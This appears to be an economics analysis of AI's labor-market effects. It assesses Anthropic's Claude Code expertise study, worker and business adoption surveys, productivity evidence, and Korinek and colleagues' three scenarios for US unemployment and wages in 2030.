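Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) comes closer to measuring professional knowledge. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, and Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do the work.

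Claude also read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale. It looked at how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The rating concerns knowledge of the task rather than of programming. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow counts as an expert.

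Anthropic then compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, by users with similar jobs:

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

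Experts recover from errors far more often than novices, but intermediate users do nearly as well as experts overall. The study is therefore better evidence for the value of competence than of mastery, and an employer could take it as a reason to hire a capable generalist instead of an expensive specialist.

Claude judges both users' expertise and their success from the same transcript, so the two measures are not independent. A user whose session goes badly may look less expert as a result. Verified success also requires hard evidence such as passing tests, and what users ask Claude to check affects their expertise rating. Someone who asks for tests is therefore likely to get a higher rating and to produce the evidence of success, even if the code is no better. Asking for tests doesn't easily explain the gap in partial success, which requires no such evidence.

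Experts also get more work out of each instruction. A typical expert prompt leads to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. Much of that difference comes from what experts work on. After Anthropic adjusts for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation and the AI model, each step up the expertise scale adds 13 percent to the output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this compounds to about 1.6 times as much output (1.13⁴), compared with more than five times before the adjustment.

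The ability to write code, by contrast, seems to be getting less scarce. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other jobs. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, although they may simply be more likely to tell Claude that they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success. These results are more encouraging for people such as accountants, who can now do part of a programmer's job, than for programmers.

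Anthropic left out sessions that ran without a person giving instructions along the way, so the study measures the value of expertise only where people were still involved. These sessions are a substantial share of Claude Code activity.

### Worried users and optimistic users

Anthropic's surveys of its users seem to contradict each other. In December 2025, 80,508 people told an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears. A fifth of them were worried about economic displacement, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (April 2026). The share of people who saw their own job at risk rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in their occupation's observed exposure. People early in their careers worried more than senior ones. Among people whom AI had not slowed down, those who reported larger gains in speed worried more.

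The June report covers a survey of about 9,700 users, whose answers Anthropic linked to samples of their Claude sessions. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Yet the people who delegated the most were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding another job. They were also more hopeful about meaning, autonomy and human contact at work.

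In the first survey, Anthropic compared occupations and counted the worries that people happened to mention about their roles. In the second, it compared people by how they used Claude and asked them directly whether AI would have a positive effect on them over the next year. A programmer could easily believe both that programming jobs are at risk and that being good with AI will keep them employed longer than their colleagues.

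Other answers in the June report fit this explanation. Fifty-seven percent of respondents said AI had made their skills more valuable, and only 10 percent thought they were likely to lose their own job. But more than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60 percent chance of losing theirs.

These people cannot all be right about themselves. If a team of ten will shrink to six and all ten expect to stay, four are wrong. Heavy delegators' optimism may reflect a real advantage over their colleagues, but it is not evidence that the team will stay the same size. Enthusiasm for AI could also explain both the delegation and the optimism. Anthropic found the same pattern after accounting for how long people had used Claude, but that is only a rough measure of enthusiasm.

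The best support for McCrory in the June survey comes from experienced workers. People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates of the share of their work AI could do that were about 10 percentage points lower than those of people in their first year. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often said it lacked judgment and an understanding of context. Experienced workers were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. They may overestimate how hard their jobs are to automate, but their answers agree with the Claude Code results on who does the planning.

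### From successful users to jobs

These findings don't establish that AI augments labor in the economy as a whole. The usage data leave out people who lost their jobs to AI, as Yin and Ogut noted, and people who were never hired. The surveys cover only Claude users who chose to answer.

Claude also grades most of the conversations, and Anthropic can't see whether anyone used the results. For the January report, researchers compared Claude's grades with a person's judgment on a small set of app conversations, and Anthropic describes its measures as accurate in direction but not exact. Random errors would tend to hide differences between users. Systematic errors are more worrying, because Claude might give fluent, confident users too much credit for both expertise and success.

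The main difficulty, which better data would not solve, is that a tool can benefit experts while employers need fewer people. Suppose a firm has 60 tasks a week. Its three experts complete 10 each and its six novices complete 5 each. With AI, an expert completes 20 and a novice 8. The technology makes everyone more productive, and it is skill-biased because experts used to be twice as productive as novices and are now two and a half times as productive. But the three experts can now do all 60 tasks, so the firm no longer needs the novices unless it finds more work to sell.

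AI sometimes helps novices more than experts. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents who received an earlier AI assistant. It made new agents about a third more productive and hardly helped the most experienced. The assistant passed on what good agents already knew, so experience mattered less. The result may differ from the one for Claude Code because customer support is fairly routine work.

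Interviews with employers provide some of the information missing from usage records. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, McCrory and other researchers conducted 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. They chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy (Faisal, 2026, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*). Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described laying off someone whose position they had eliminated (Neely, 2026, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*). One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90 percent after an AI agent started checking documents against the company's rules.

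Another company decided it didn't need junior analysts because its executives could now query databases themselves with Claude's help. The usage data would accurately show those executives as skilled people using AI to extend their abilities, but it would leave out the junior analysts.

The interviews and the survey of 81,000 users also differ on who benefits. In the survey, most people who said who gained from their higher productivity named themselves. Among the uses with a clear benefit that companies described in the interviews, 55 percent raised the company's output, 19 percent cut its costs and 7 percent helped employees directly, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026). The survey went only to people with personal accounts, who probably keep more of the benefit than people using an employer's software.

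Expertise could even become more valuable because of a shortage of experts. If companies hire fewer beginners, fewer people will get the practice they need to become experts. Huxiu describes law firms that now have junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together so that the juniors still develop judgment, which may work, but only for the juniors a firm still hires.

### Expertise as agents work longer alone

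In the Claude Code study, Anthropic wrote that falling returns to expertise would suggest that models were starting to supply the judgment that users now bring. It has not released another Economic Index report that could test this. In mid-November 2026, the index still gave 26 June as its last update. According to Anthropic's *Economics* page, the company's economists had moved on to narrower subjects, including scientists' use of Claude, robots and agents that trade on people's behalf. The published success rates for experts and novices therefore end in April, and they pool seven months in which the models changed considerably.

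The June report already suggested that people do less of a task themselves when a product makes it easy to delegate. The typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in the app or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code overall, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the work within the same tasks. How much a person contributes to a given task can therefore vary with the product they use.

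The most recent direct evidence comes from Anthropic's staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, employees' agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that employees spent about 22 percent of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier.

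Hiring managers at the company had also begun to emphasize autonomy and judgment more relative to technical expertise and implementation. This looks like the warning sign that 新智元 drew from McCrory's essay, that human expertise might matter less once agents do the work. It suggests that the range of protected expertise is narrowing, though it does not flatly contradict the Claude Code study, in which knowing what to ask for mattered more than knowing how to program. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports that demand for performance engineers, highly skilled specialists who make software run faster, changed almost overnight.

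About a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said in April that they had hired fewer people because of AI. The company still tripled in size over the year, so these managers were hiring fewer people than they otherwise would have, not shrinking their teams. Bot Mutiny reported that outside researchers questioned the study's framing and the motives behind it, when Anthropic was expected to list its shares soon. Managers' statements about which skills they value are also weaker evidence than the wages they pay, and the published findings do not include wages by type of skill.

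Scientists appear to be keeping for themselves the parts of their work that they consider most important. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* covers a November study of 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis made up 34 percent of Claude sessions and 48 percent of Claude Code sessions, compared with an estimated 28 percent of researchers' working time. Scientists in Anthropic's survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis.

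The demand for experts need not fall even if agents complete more work without help. Suppose a researcher gives agents 10 tasks a week and they complete 20 percent of them unaided, so 8 need help. If the success rate doubles to 40 percent and the researcher assigns 20 tasks a week, 12 need help. At a success rate of 95 percent, however, even 100 tasks a week would leave only 5 that needed help.

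## Slow adoption as a rival explanation

McCrory argues that AI has not significantly affected the labor market because it makes skilled people more productive. Slow adoption is another possible explanation. AI may already be able to replace far more work than it does, but most employers may not yet have reorganized to use it that way.

If AI works best alongside skilled people, wider adoption gives more workers a useful tool, and the labor market could stay stable for as long as AI needs skilled people's help. If employers are merely slow to adopt AI, wider adoption will bring the delayed job losses, and low unemployment in 2026 is a poor guide to 2029. McCrory's one-year forecast cannot separate the two explanations, because both are compatible with little change by July 2027.

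McCrory accepts part of the rival explanation. In a June interview on the Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots, the first reason he gave for the lack of an effect on the labor market was that technology takes time to spread (The Transcript Desk, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*). He repeated the point on 23 September in a discussion at Harvard with Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist. According to Wallstreetcn, McCrory said a general-purpose technology of the 20th century took about 50 years to spread through the economy, though AI is spreading much faster.

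Furman raised the case of an AI model replacing his research assistant. McCrory saw this as both augmentation and displacement, because it would help Furman and put the assistant out of work, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). The two explanations can therefore both be true, since AI may complement experts now and still threaten their assistants once the experts' employers use it fully.

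### How many businesses use AI

The figure of about 20 percent in McCrory's essay matches the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of businesses said they used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) puts the share at 25.0 percent by early December 2026, with 28.2 percent expecting to use AI within six months. Adoption was 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

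Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the Census Bureau has changed the question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about any business function. The wording changed again on 19 October 2026 because of an executive order, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly known as AI, and gives longer examples of what counts. The December figure probably reflects the new wording, which may have changed some answers.

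Other surveys give very different rates. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares the Census figure with one from the consultancy McKinsey and one from Ramp, a company that handles business payments. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) also uses Ramp's data. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

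| Source | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | A US business used AI in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | A business in Ramp's data paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | An executive's firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | A respondent's organization regularly uses AI | Nearly 90% |

The Census figure is the best of these for the US economy as a whole, because the survey is nationally representative. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue, and Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses. But the Census figure counts a firm with three employees the same as one with 30,000, and large firms use AI more. In Willison's averages for the period to early October, the share using AI was 40.7 percent among businesses with at least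 250 employees and 23.3 percent among those with one to four.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, adjusts for firm size. Around the turn of the year, 18 percent of firms used AI, and those firms accounted for 32 percent of employment. The 32 percent may include workers who did not use AI themselves.

### How much they use it

A count of firms using AI also doesn't measure how much work AI does in each one. Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group contrasts a business whose workers need AI to make what it sells with one that has only automated customer service, though both count as users. In the Census working paper, 57 percent of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

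Surveys of workers come closer to measuring depth of use. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports Gallup's finding that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16 percent used it daily. Frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort. In *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, Chalfant (2026) reports that a separate study involving Gallup found weekly use to be 28 percent.

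Some workers use AI even though their employer has not adopted it. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that in November 2025 about 41 percent of individuals in one survey were using generative AI for work, while about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI.

The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If the 28 percent of employees who use AI weekly also used it for 1.5 hours, and each hour of use saved an hour of work, the saving in a 40-hour week would be 0.28 × 1.5 ÷ 40, or about 1 percent of all working time. A saving that small would be hard to find in national employment data even if employers turned all of it into job cuts.

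Nine in ten of these executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their own firms over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent on average. If that average held for the United States, employment would fall by about 1.2 million jobs, a much smaller loss than Amodei's forecast implies. Employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

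AI has also been slow to affect profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of respondents reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. Nearly nine in ten said their organizations used AI, so fewer than half of that group had seen an effect. Slow reorganization would explain this, but so would competition that forces companies to pass the savings on to customers, or AI being less useful than its buyers hoped.

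### Whether deeper use costs jobs

If slow adoption is hiding job losses, the firms that have adopted AI most extensively should already be cutting jobs, whereas if AI mainly complements workers, these firms should keep their staff or expand.

The Census working paper has evidence for both explanations. Two-thirds of firms using AI said they used it only to augment tasks, and just 2 percent of firms reported a decrease in employment because of AI. But decreases were more common among firms that used AI in more functions and had invested more in changing their operations. Use by individual workers had no significant link to employment decreases once the researchers accounted for those two factors.

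This finding is a reason for caution about McCrory's explanation. Much early AI use consists of individuals asking a chatbot for help, which appears to do little harm to employment. If firms now build AI into whole functions, its past effect on jobs may not predict its future effect. However, the finding is only a correlation, and a company that already wants to cut costs may invest in AI for that reason. Danish workplaces that adopted AI also created and eliminated jobs at the same rate as other workplaces.

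Economists at Goldman Sachs also found a link across industries. Outside manufacturing, industries with higher AI adoption had weaker payroll growth, and higher adoption also went with higher unemployment, according to Lichtenberg. In June the bank estimated AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries, or about 132,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the labor force. This link is weaker evidence than a comparison of similar firms would be, because the early adopters include the technology industry, where hiring had already slumped for other reasons.

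### The productivity J-curve

Slow reorganization can also hide AI's effect on productivity. In a productivity J-curve, a new technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it. Firms have to put their data in order, train people and redesign their work before they benefit. Official statistics count the hours people spend on this but mostly leave out the value of what they create.

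In a hypothetical firm, 100 workers make 100 units a year. In the first year of the firm's AI project, five of them spend all their time organizing records, so the firm makes 95 units and its measured productivity falls by 5 percent. Two years later, the AI system works well and the same 100 people make 110 units. Measured productivity has risen 16 percent from its low point, although the firm is only 10 percent more productive than when it started.

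Employment could follow a similar path. The firm needs all its staff during the reorganization, but afterward it could make the original 100 units with 91 people. Job cuts might therefore follow a period of heavy investment and steady employment, unless customers want to buy more.

Furman used himself as an example at Harvard. He had written 900,000 lines of code in six months, which he thought would make him more efficient for the rest of his life, but he had not produced much else in that time. McCrory said this was a good point and that firms need to make complementary investments.

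He had described those investments on Odd Lots. When businesses build Claude into their own systems, complex tasks need disproportionately more background information than simple ones. That information may be behind an internal firewall or known only to a colleague. Workers also have to be willing to share it, and the host Joe Weisenthal pointed out that this knowledge may be the only thing keeping them employed.

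Earlier technologies had similar delays. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said on the podcast that existing factories first used electricity for light bulbs and other small changes, while the large gains came from new factories designed around it. Rinehart (2026) said in Senate testimony that farmers in the Wheat Belt adopted tractors in the 1920s, but that tractors took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt.

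In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson said that the United States was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve, when the delayed gains from a new technology start to appear, according to Fortune's *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (2026). Stephen Brown of Capital Economics saw support for a large AI effect in the information and communication technology industries, where output had risen while employment fell. If he is right, AI has already caused some job losses in these industries.

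The J-curve is plausible, but it can be used to explain away almost any lack of results, since a technology that never pays off looks the same at first. The evidence for it would be stronger if firms that invested early pulled ahead of similar firms that didn't. The Census working paper finds that broader use of AI is associated with better commercial performance, though successful firms can also afford more AI.

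### What the productivity data show

McCrory cites the rise in output-per-hour growth from 1.6 percent a year before the pandemic to 2.0 percent since early 2022. He also cites faster growth in sectors that use more AI, which is more informative than the national average. On Odd Lots, he called this pattern "suggestive" and said it remained after he controlled for the sectors' pre-pandemic growth and some of their strength early in the recovery.

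Total factor productivity (TFP) is less encouraging. In June McCrory said it was "sending the opposite signal", and that its growth was arguably lower still after adjusting for how intensively firms used their equipment. Output per hour and TFP are related roughly as follows:

growth in output per hour = TFP growth + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour.

With a capital share of 40 percent, raising annual growth in equipment and software per hour worked by one percentage point would add 0.4 points to growth in output per hour, enough to account for the entire difference between 1.6 and 2.0 percent. Such a rise in investment is plausible, because Goldman puts annual spending on AI hardware at $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1 percent of GDP. Part of the improvement could therefore come from building data centers rather than from using AI well.

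Weak TFP growth is inconclusive, because the J-curve predicts it during the investment phase. Furman noted that productivity had grown by 13 percent since 2019, but he was unsure whether AI had contributed half a percentage point or nothing. He also thought most of the growth had come before the past year, which makes it harder to attribute to the newest AI systems.

### AI output that grew by 2,000 percent a year

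McCrory's figure for the growth of quality-adjusted AI output comes from *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026). Anton Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the company McCrory works for, but he did this research in his academic posts.

Korinek and McKelvey started with the electricity that US data centers use for AI. From this they estimated how many hours the chips ran and what renting them would have cost, which came to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. They then adjusted for quality. The price of AI output at a fixed score on standard tests fell by about 94 percent a year, so they counted each dollar spent on running models as buying roughly 16 times as much as a year earlier. For training new models, they used a separate estimate of how fast training methods improve.

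| US measure | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | 142% |
| Physical computing | 214% |
| Quality-adjusted output from running models | 3,754% |
| Quality-adjusted training of new models | 788% |
| Total quality-adjusted output | 2,271% |

By this total, output was about 24 times the previous year's, while spending was 2.4 times as large. Someone who spent the same amount in both years on the same kind of AI-written email would have bought 16 times as much "output" in the second year, even if the emails were no better. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain. They also had to assume that about half of all computing goes to research and training, which employers elsewhere do not use directly.

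Demirer and colleagues, whose price data the estimate uses, found that the average price customers paid per unit of text stayed roughly constant. Customers were therefore buying better models rather than just paying less for the same quality, but this doesn't show how much more useful the better models were to them.

The 2,000 percent figure is best understood as growth in AI capacity, not in the work AI does for employers. It therefore gives little support to McCrory's argument that an effect on jobs should be visible by now. If anything, it supports the slow-adoption explanation, since capacity grew 24-fold in a year while the share of firms using AI rose by a few percentage points.

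### The estimate of 1.8 points a year

Anthropic has also estimated how much productivity would rise if everyone adopted AI. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) had Claude examine 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task took with its help and how long it would have taken a professional without it. The average task was estimated to take about 90 minutes without Claude and about 80 percent less time with it.

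They then added up the savings across the economy with Hulten's theorem, which weights each improvement by its economic importance. In simplified form,

total gain = sum over all tasks of (share of US wages × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)).

Suppose workers in an occupation earn 1 percent of all US wages and spend a fifth of their time on a task that AI shortens from 60 to 12 minutes. The time saved adds 0.01 × 0.2 × ln(5), or about 0.3 percent, to national productivity. Tasks missing from the sample add nothing. Tamkin and McCrory spread the total over ten years and got 1.8 percentage points a year, roughly double the recent growth rate. Software developers account for 19 percent of the gain.

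The time savings are the weakest part of the estimate. Claude has no data on how long people spend checking or fixing its work after a conversation ends. Tamkin and McCrory note that randomized trials have found savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and one found a loss of time, though some of the trials used older models. If the typical saving were 40 percent instead of 80, the formula would give about 0.6 points a year.

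Claude's estimates of how long tasks take are also imprecise. On 1,000 software tasks, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded completion times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is respectable, but Claude saw only a short description of each task, and the test didn't cover other kinds of work. People also probably use Claude where it helps most, whereas the calculation applies the saving to every instance of a task.

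Hulten's theorem is an approximation that works best for small changes, and an 80 percent cut in time is large. If slower tasks delay the rest of a job, the real gain will be lower. Anthropic's own January 2026 estimates, which allowed for Claude's failures, were 1.0 to 1.2 points, but McCrory was still citing 1.8 at Harvard in September.

The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes AI stays as capable as it was in late 2025 and leaves out gains from reorganizing firms or speeding up research. But it also assumes that AI will reach the whole economy within ten years, so it is not evidence of whether adoption will be slow. If the same total gain took 20 years, it would add only 0.9 percentage points a year.

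## Anthropic's model of the economy to 2030

The unemployment figures for 2026 are consistent both with AI never having much effect on the labor market and with large effects that are still a few years away. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones et al., 2026), which McCrory co-wrote, works out what both futures would look like. It describes three scenarios for the US economy at the start of 2030. In the most extreme one, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, which is within the range Amodei warned of.

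Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios and write that none can yet be ruled out. Their model calculates how much unemployment would follow if AI did a given amount of work by 2030, but it provides no evidence that AI will do that much.

### How much work AI does

The economists divide American workers into two groups. Managers, professionals, salespeople and office workers, 62.4 percent of the total, have cognitive jobs, which AI can affect. Electricians, cooks, drivers and everyone else have jobs that it cannot affect directly. Three numbers then describe AI's progress:

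- *m* is the share of all work, measured by wages, that AI is capable of affecting.
- *d* is the share of that work for which people actually use AI.
- *a* is the productivity gain on that work, measured as a logarithm. A gain of 0.45 means that each task costs 36 percent less.

AI does *m* × *d* of all work, either alone or together with a person. The effect on total factor productivity is approximately

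productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a,

where 0.6 is the share of national income that goes to workers. This is Hulten's theorem again, the method that Tamkin and McCrory used.

For mid-2026, the economists set *m* at 14 percent, the average observed exposure across all jobs, and *d* at 10 percent, a judgment that draws on the Census Bureau's survey of businesses. Multiplied together, these imply that AI does about 1.4 percent of all work. They put the gain per task at 0.30 to 0.45, based on field trials and leading firms, which is about a quarter of the gain that Tamkin and McCrory estimated from Claude conversations.

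In the substantial scenario, *m* is 30 percent in 2030, *d* is 40 percent and *a* is 0.45. Productivity rises by about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2 percent. GDP rises by more, 8.3 percent, because AI makes capital more profitable and companies build more of it.

### How workers and owners divide the gains

The next assumption is how much of AI's work is automated, with no worker doing the task. Call this share *ψ*. Automation moves a task's entire wage bill to the owners of capital, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. Some new tasks for people may also appear, and *ρ* is the number of new tasks per automated one. The proportional change in workers' share of income is then approximately

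−(1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d + ½ × ψ × m × d × a − ⅓ × Δr,

where *Δr* is the proportional rise in the cost of renting capital.

The first term measures the work people lose. The second is the weak-link effect, which shifts spending toward the tasks people still do. The third reflects scarce capital becoming more expensive and taking a larger share of spending. With the substantial scenario's values (*ψ* = 0.75, *ρ* = 0.25 and *Δr* = 0.045), the sum is −0.068 + 0.020 − 0.015, or about −6 percent, which lowers workers' share of national income from 60 to about 56 percent.

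The average wage follows a different rule:

change in average wage ≈ m × d × a − ⅔ × Δr.

In the same scenario this gives 0.054 − 0.030, a gain of about 2 percent. Automation lowers the average wage only by raising the cost of capital. If companies could get unlimited capital at the old price, *Δr* would be zero and the average wage would rise by the full 5.4 percent, but if capital were scarce enough, the average wage would fall.

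### From lost tasks to unemployment

AI lowers the number of workers that employers want in cognitive jobs and raises it elsewhere. The increase elsewhere is approximately

(1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d + ½ × (1 − ψ) × m × d × a,

or 7 percent in the substantial scenario. The cognitive group is larger, so the same number of people is about 4.5 percent of its jobs. If everyone could switch at once, unemployment would not change.

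Two obstacles slow the switch. The first is that pay in cognitive jobs doesn't fall immediately to the level at which employers would keep everyone. Korinek and colleagues assume pay closes half the gap each year. Employers who want fewer people at the current wage first leave vacancies unfilled, then lay workers off.

The other obstacle is the job search itself. A software engineer can't become an electrician overnight, so the economists count a displaced cognitive worker as only a fraction *μ* of a job seeker in the other group:

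effective job seekers for other jobs = unemployed people from those jobs + μ × unemployed cognitive workers.

The economists estimate from CPS data that *μ* is normally 0.17. Managers and professionals switch less easily than that average suggests. Only 10 percent of those who find work after being unemployed take a job outside the cognitive group, compared with 28 percent of sales and office workers. The economists therefore use lower values of *μ* in the more disruptive scenarios. They then calculate the unemployment rate by adding up departures, layoffs and hires month by month.

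In the model, about 0.63 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs in a normal month, or 7 percent a year. Cognitive employment falls by 3.9 percent over three and a half years in the substantial scenario, so employers could make the whole cut by not replacing workers who leave. This fits the evidence that hiring weakens before layoffs rise. However, the economists assume that newcomers to the labor force join both groups in proportion to their size, so the model cannot show whether the harm falls mostly on young people.

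### The three scenarios

The scenarios start from the same estimates of AI's reach and use in mid-2026 and differ in what happens next.

| Assumption for early 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI can affect (*m*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of it for which people use AI (*d*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done by or with AI (*m* × *d*) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Extra output per unit of cost on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
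| Share automated (*ψ*) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task (*ρ*) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ease of switching groups (*μ*) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive tool that accompanies the paper, describes AI in the substantial scenario as capable of half of all knowledge work. But people in that scenario use AI for only about a fifth of cognitive work in 2030. AI does nearly half only in the extreme scenario.

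| Result in early 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
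| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The modest scenario would be hard to notice, because four years of AI would add about ten months of ordinary growth. In the substantial scenario, the economy would grow faster than in the best year of the dot-com boom (4.7 percent in 1999), but unemployment would still be below 5 percent, so a reader of the jobs report could easily miss the change.

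In all three scenarios, cognitive workers' wages grow more slowly than other workers'. This seems to conflict with McCrory's description of AI as skill-biased. Both could be true if AI favors skilled workers now and competes with them later, but the paper treats everyone within a group as identical, so it can't show that change.

Workers as a whole earn about the same in the extreme scenario as they would without AI, because labor's 45 percent share of a much larger economy equals about 60 percent of the smaller one. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, emphasizes this result because people often assume that a falling labor share means falling labor income.

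But that total includes a 31 percent fall in the combined pay of cognitive workers, offset by gains in other jobs. Korinek and colleagues calculate that making up the loss would take transfers worth about 9 percent of GDP, close to the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare. The economy could afford this, but they note that no country has ever made transfers of that scale in response to technological change.

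The reassuring total also changes under different assumptions. In one variant the economists describe, AI spreads as in the substantial scenario and automates as heavily as in the extreme one, but capital is scarce. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but labor income is lower, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the GDP gain.

### What it takes to reach Amodei's range

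An unemployment rate of 11.9 percent would leave more than 20 million Americans out of work, nearly three times as many as in June 2026. The scenario is set at the start of 2030, a few months before the end of the window in Amodei's May 2025 forecast, so it would fulfill the lower part of that forecast.

Reaching that level requires several strong assumptions at once. The share of work done by or with AI must rise about twentyfold in three and a half years. AI must automate nine-tenths of that work and create no new tasks for people, and displaced workers must find it about four times as hard as usual to compete for other kinds of job. The extreme scenario also assumes that employers outside the cognitive group advertise new jobs faster than in the other scenarios, which makes that level harder to reach.

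Even all of this isn't enough unless wages are slow to fall. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different speeds of adjustment:

| Gap in cognitive pay that closes each year | Cognitive wage compared with no AI | Unemployment, all workers |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, at once | −42.2% | 3.1% |
| Half | −11.5% | 11.9% |
| A quarter | −2.9% | 13.9% |
| A tenth | +2.8% | 15.2% |

The same AI could therefore cause mass unemployment or almost none, depending on how quickly pay adjusts. If pay adjusted at once, unemployment would be lower than in 2026, but cognitive workers would earn 42 percent less than they would without AI. Amodei's warning about an "unemployed or very-low-wage" class covers both outcomes, but his figure of 10 to 20 percent covers only unemployment. The economists chose the half-a-year figure from conflicting evidence. Employers rarely cut the pay of people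 they keep, but displaced workers who find new jobs often take pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent.

Unemployment doesn't reach 20 percent in any of the published results. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows faster than the 10 percent a year that Amodei paired with that figure, but unemployment is considerably lower. Unemployment in the upper half of his range would probably require something the paper leaves out, such as a collapse in spending.

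### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how long displaced workers will search for jobs. They ran the model on the responses of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment of 4.6 percent. About 10 percent of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario, according to Anthropic.

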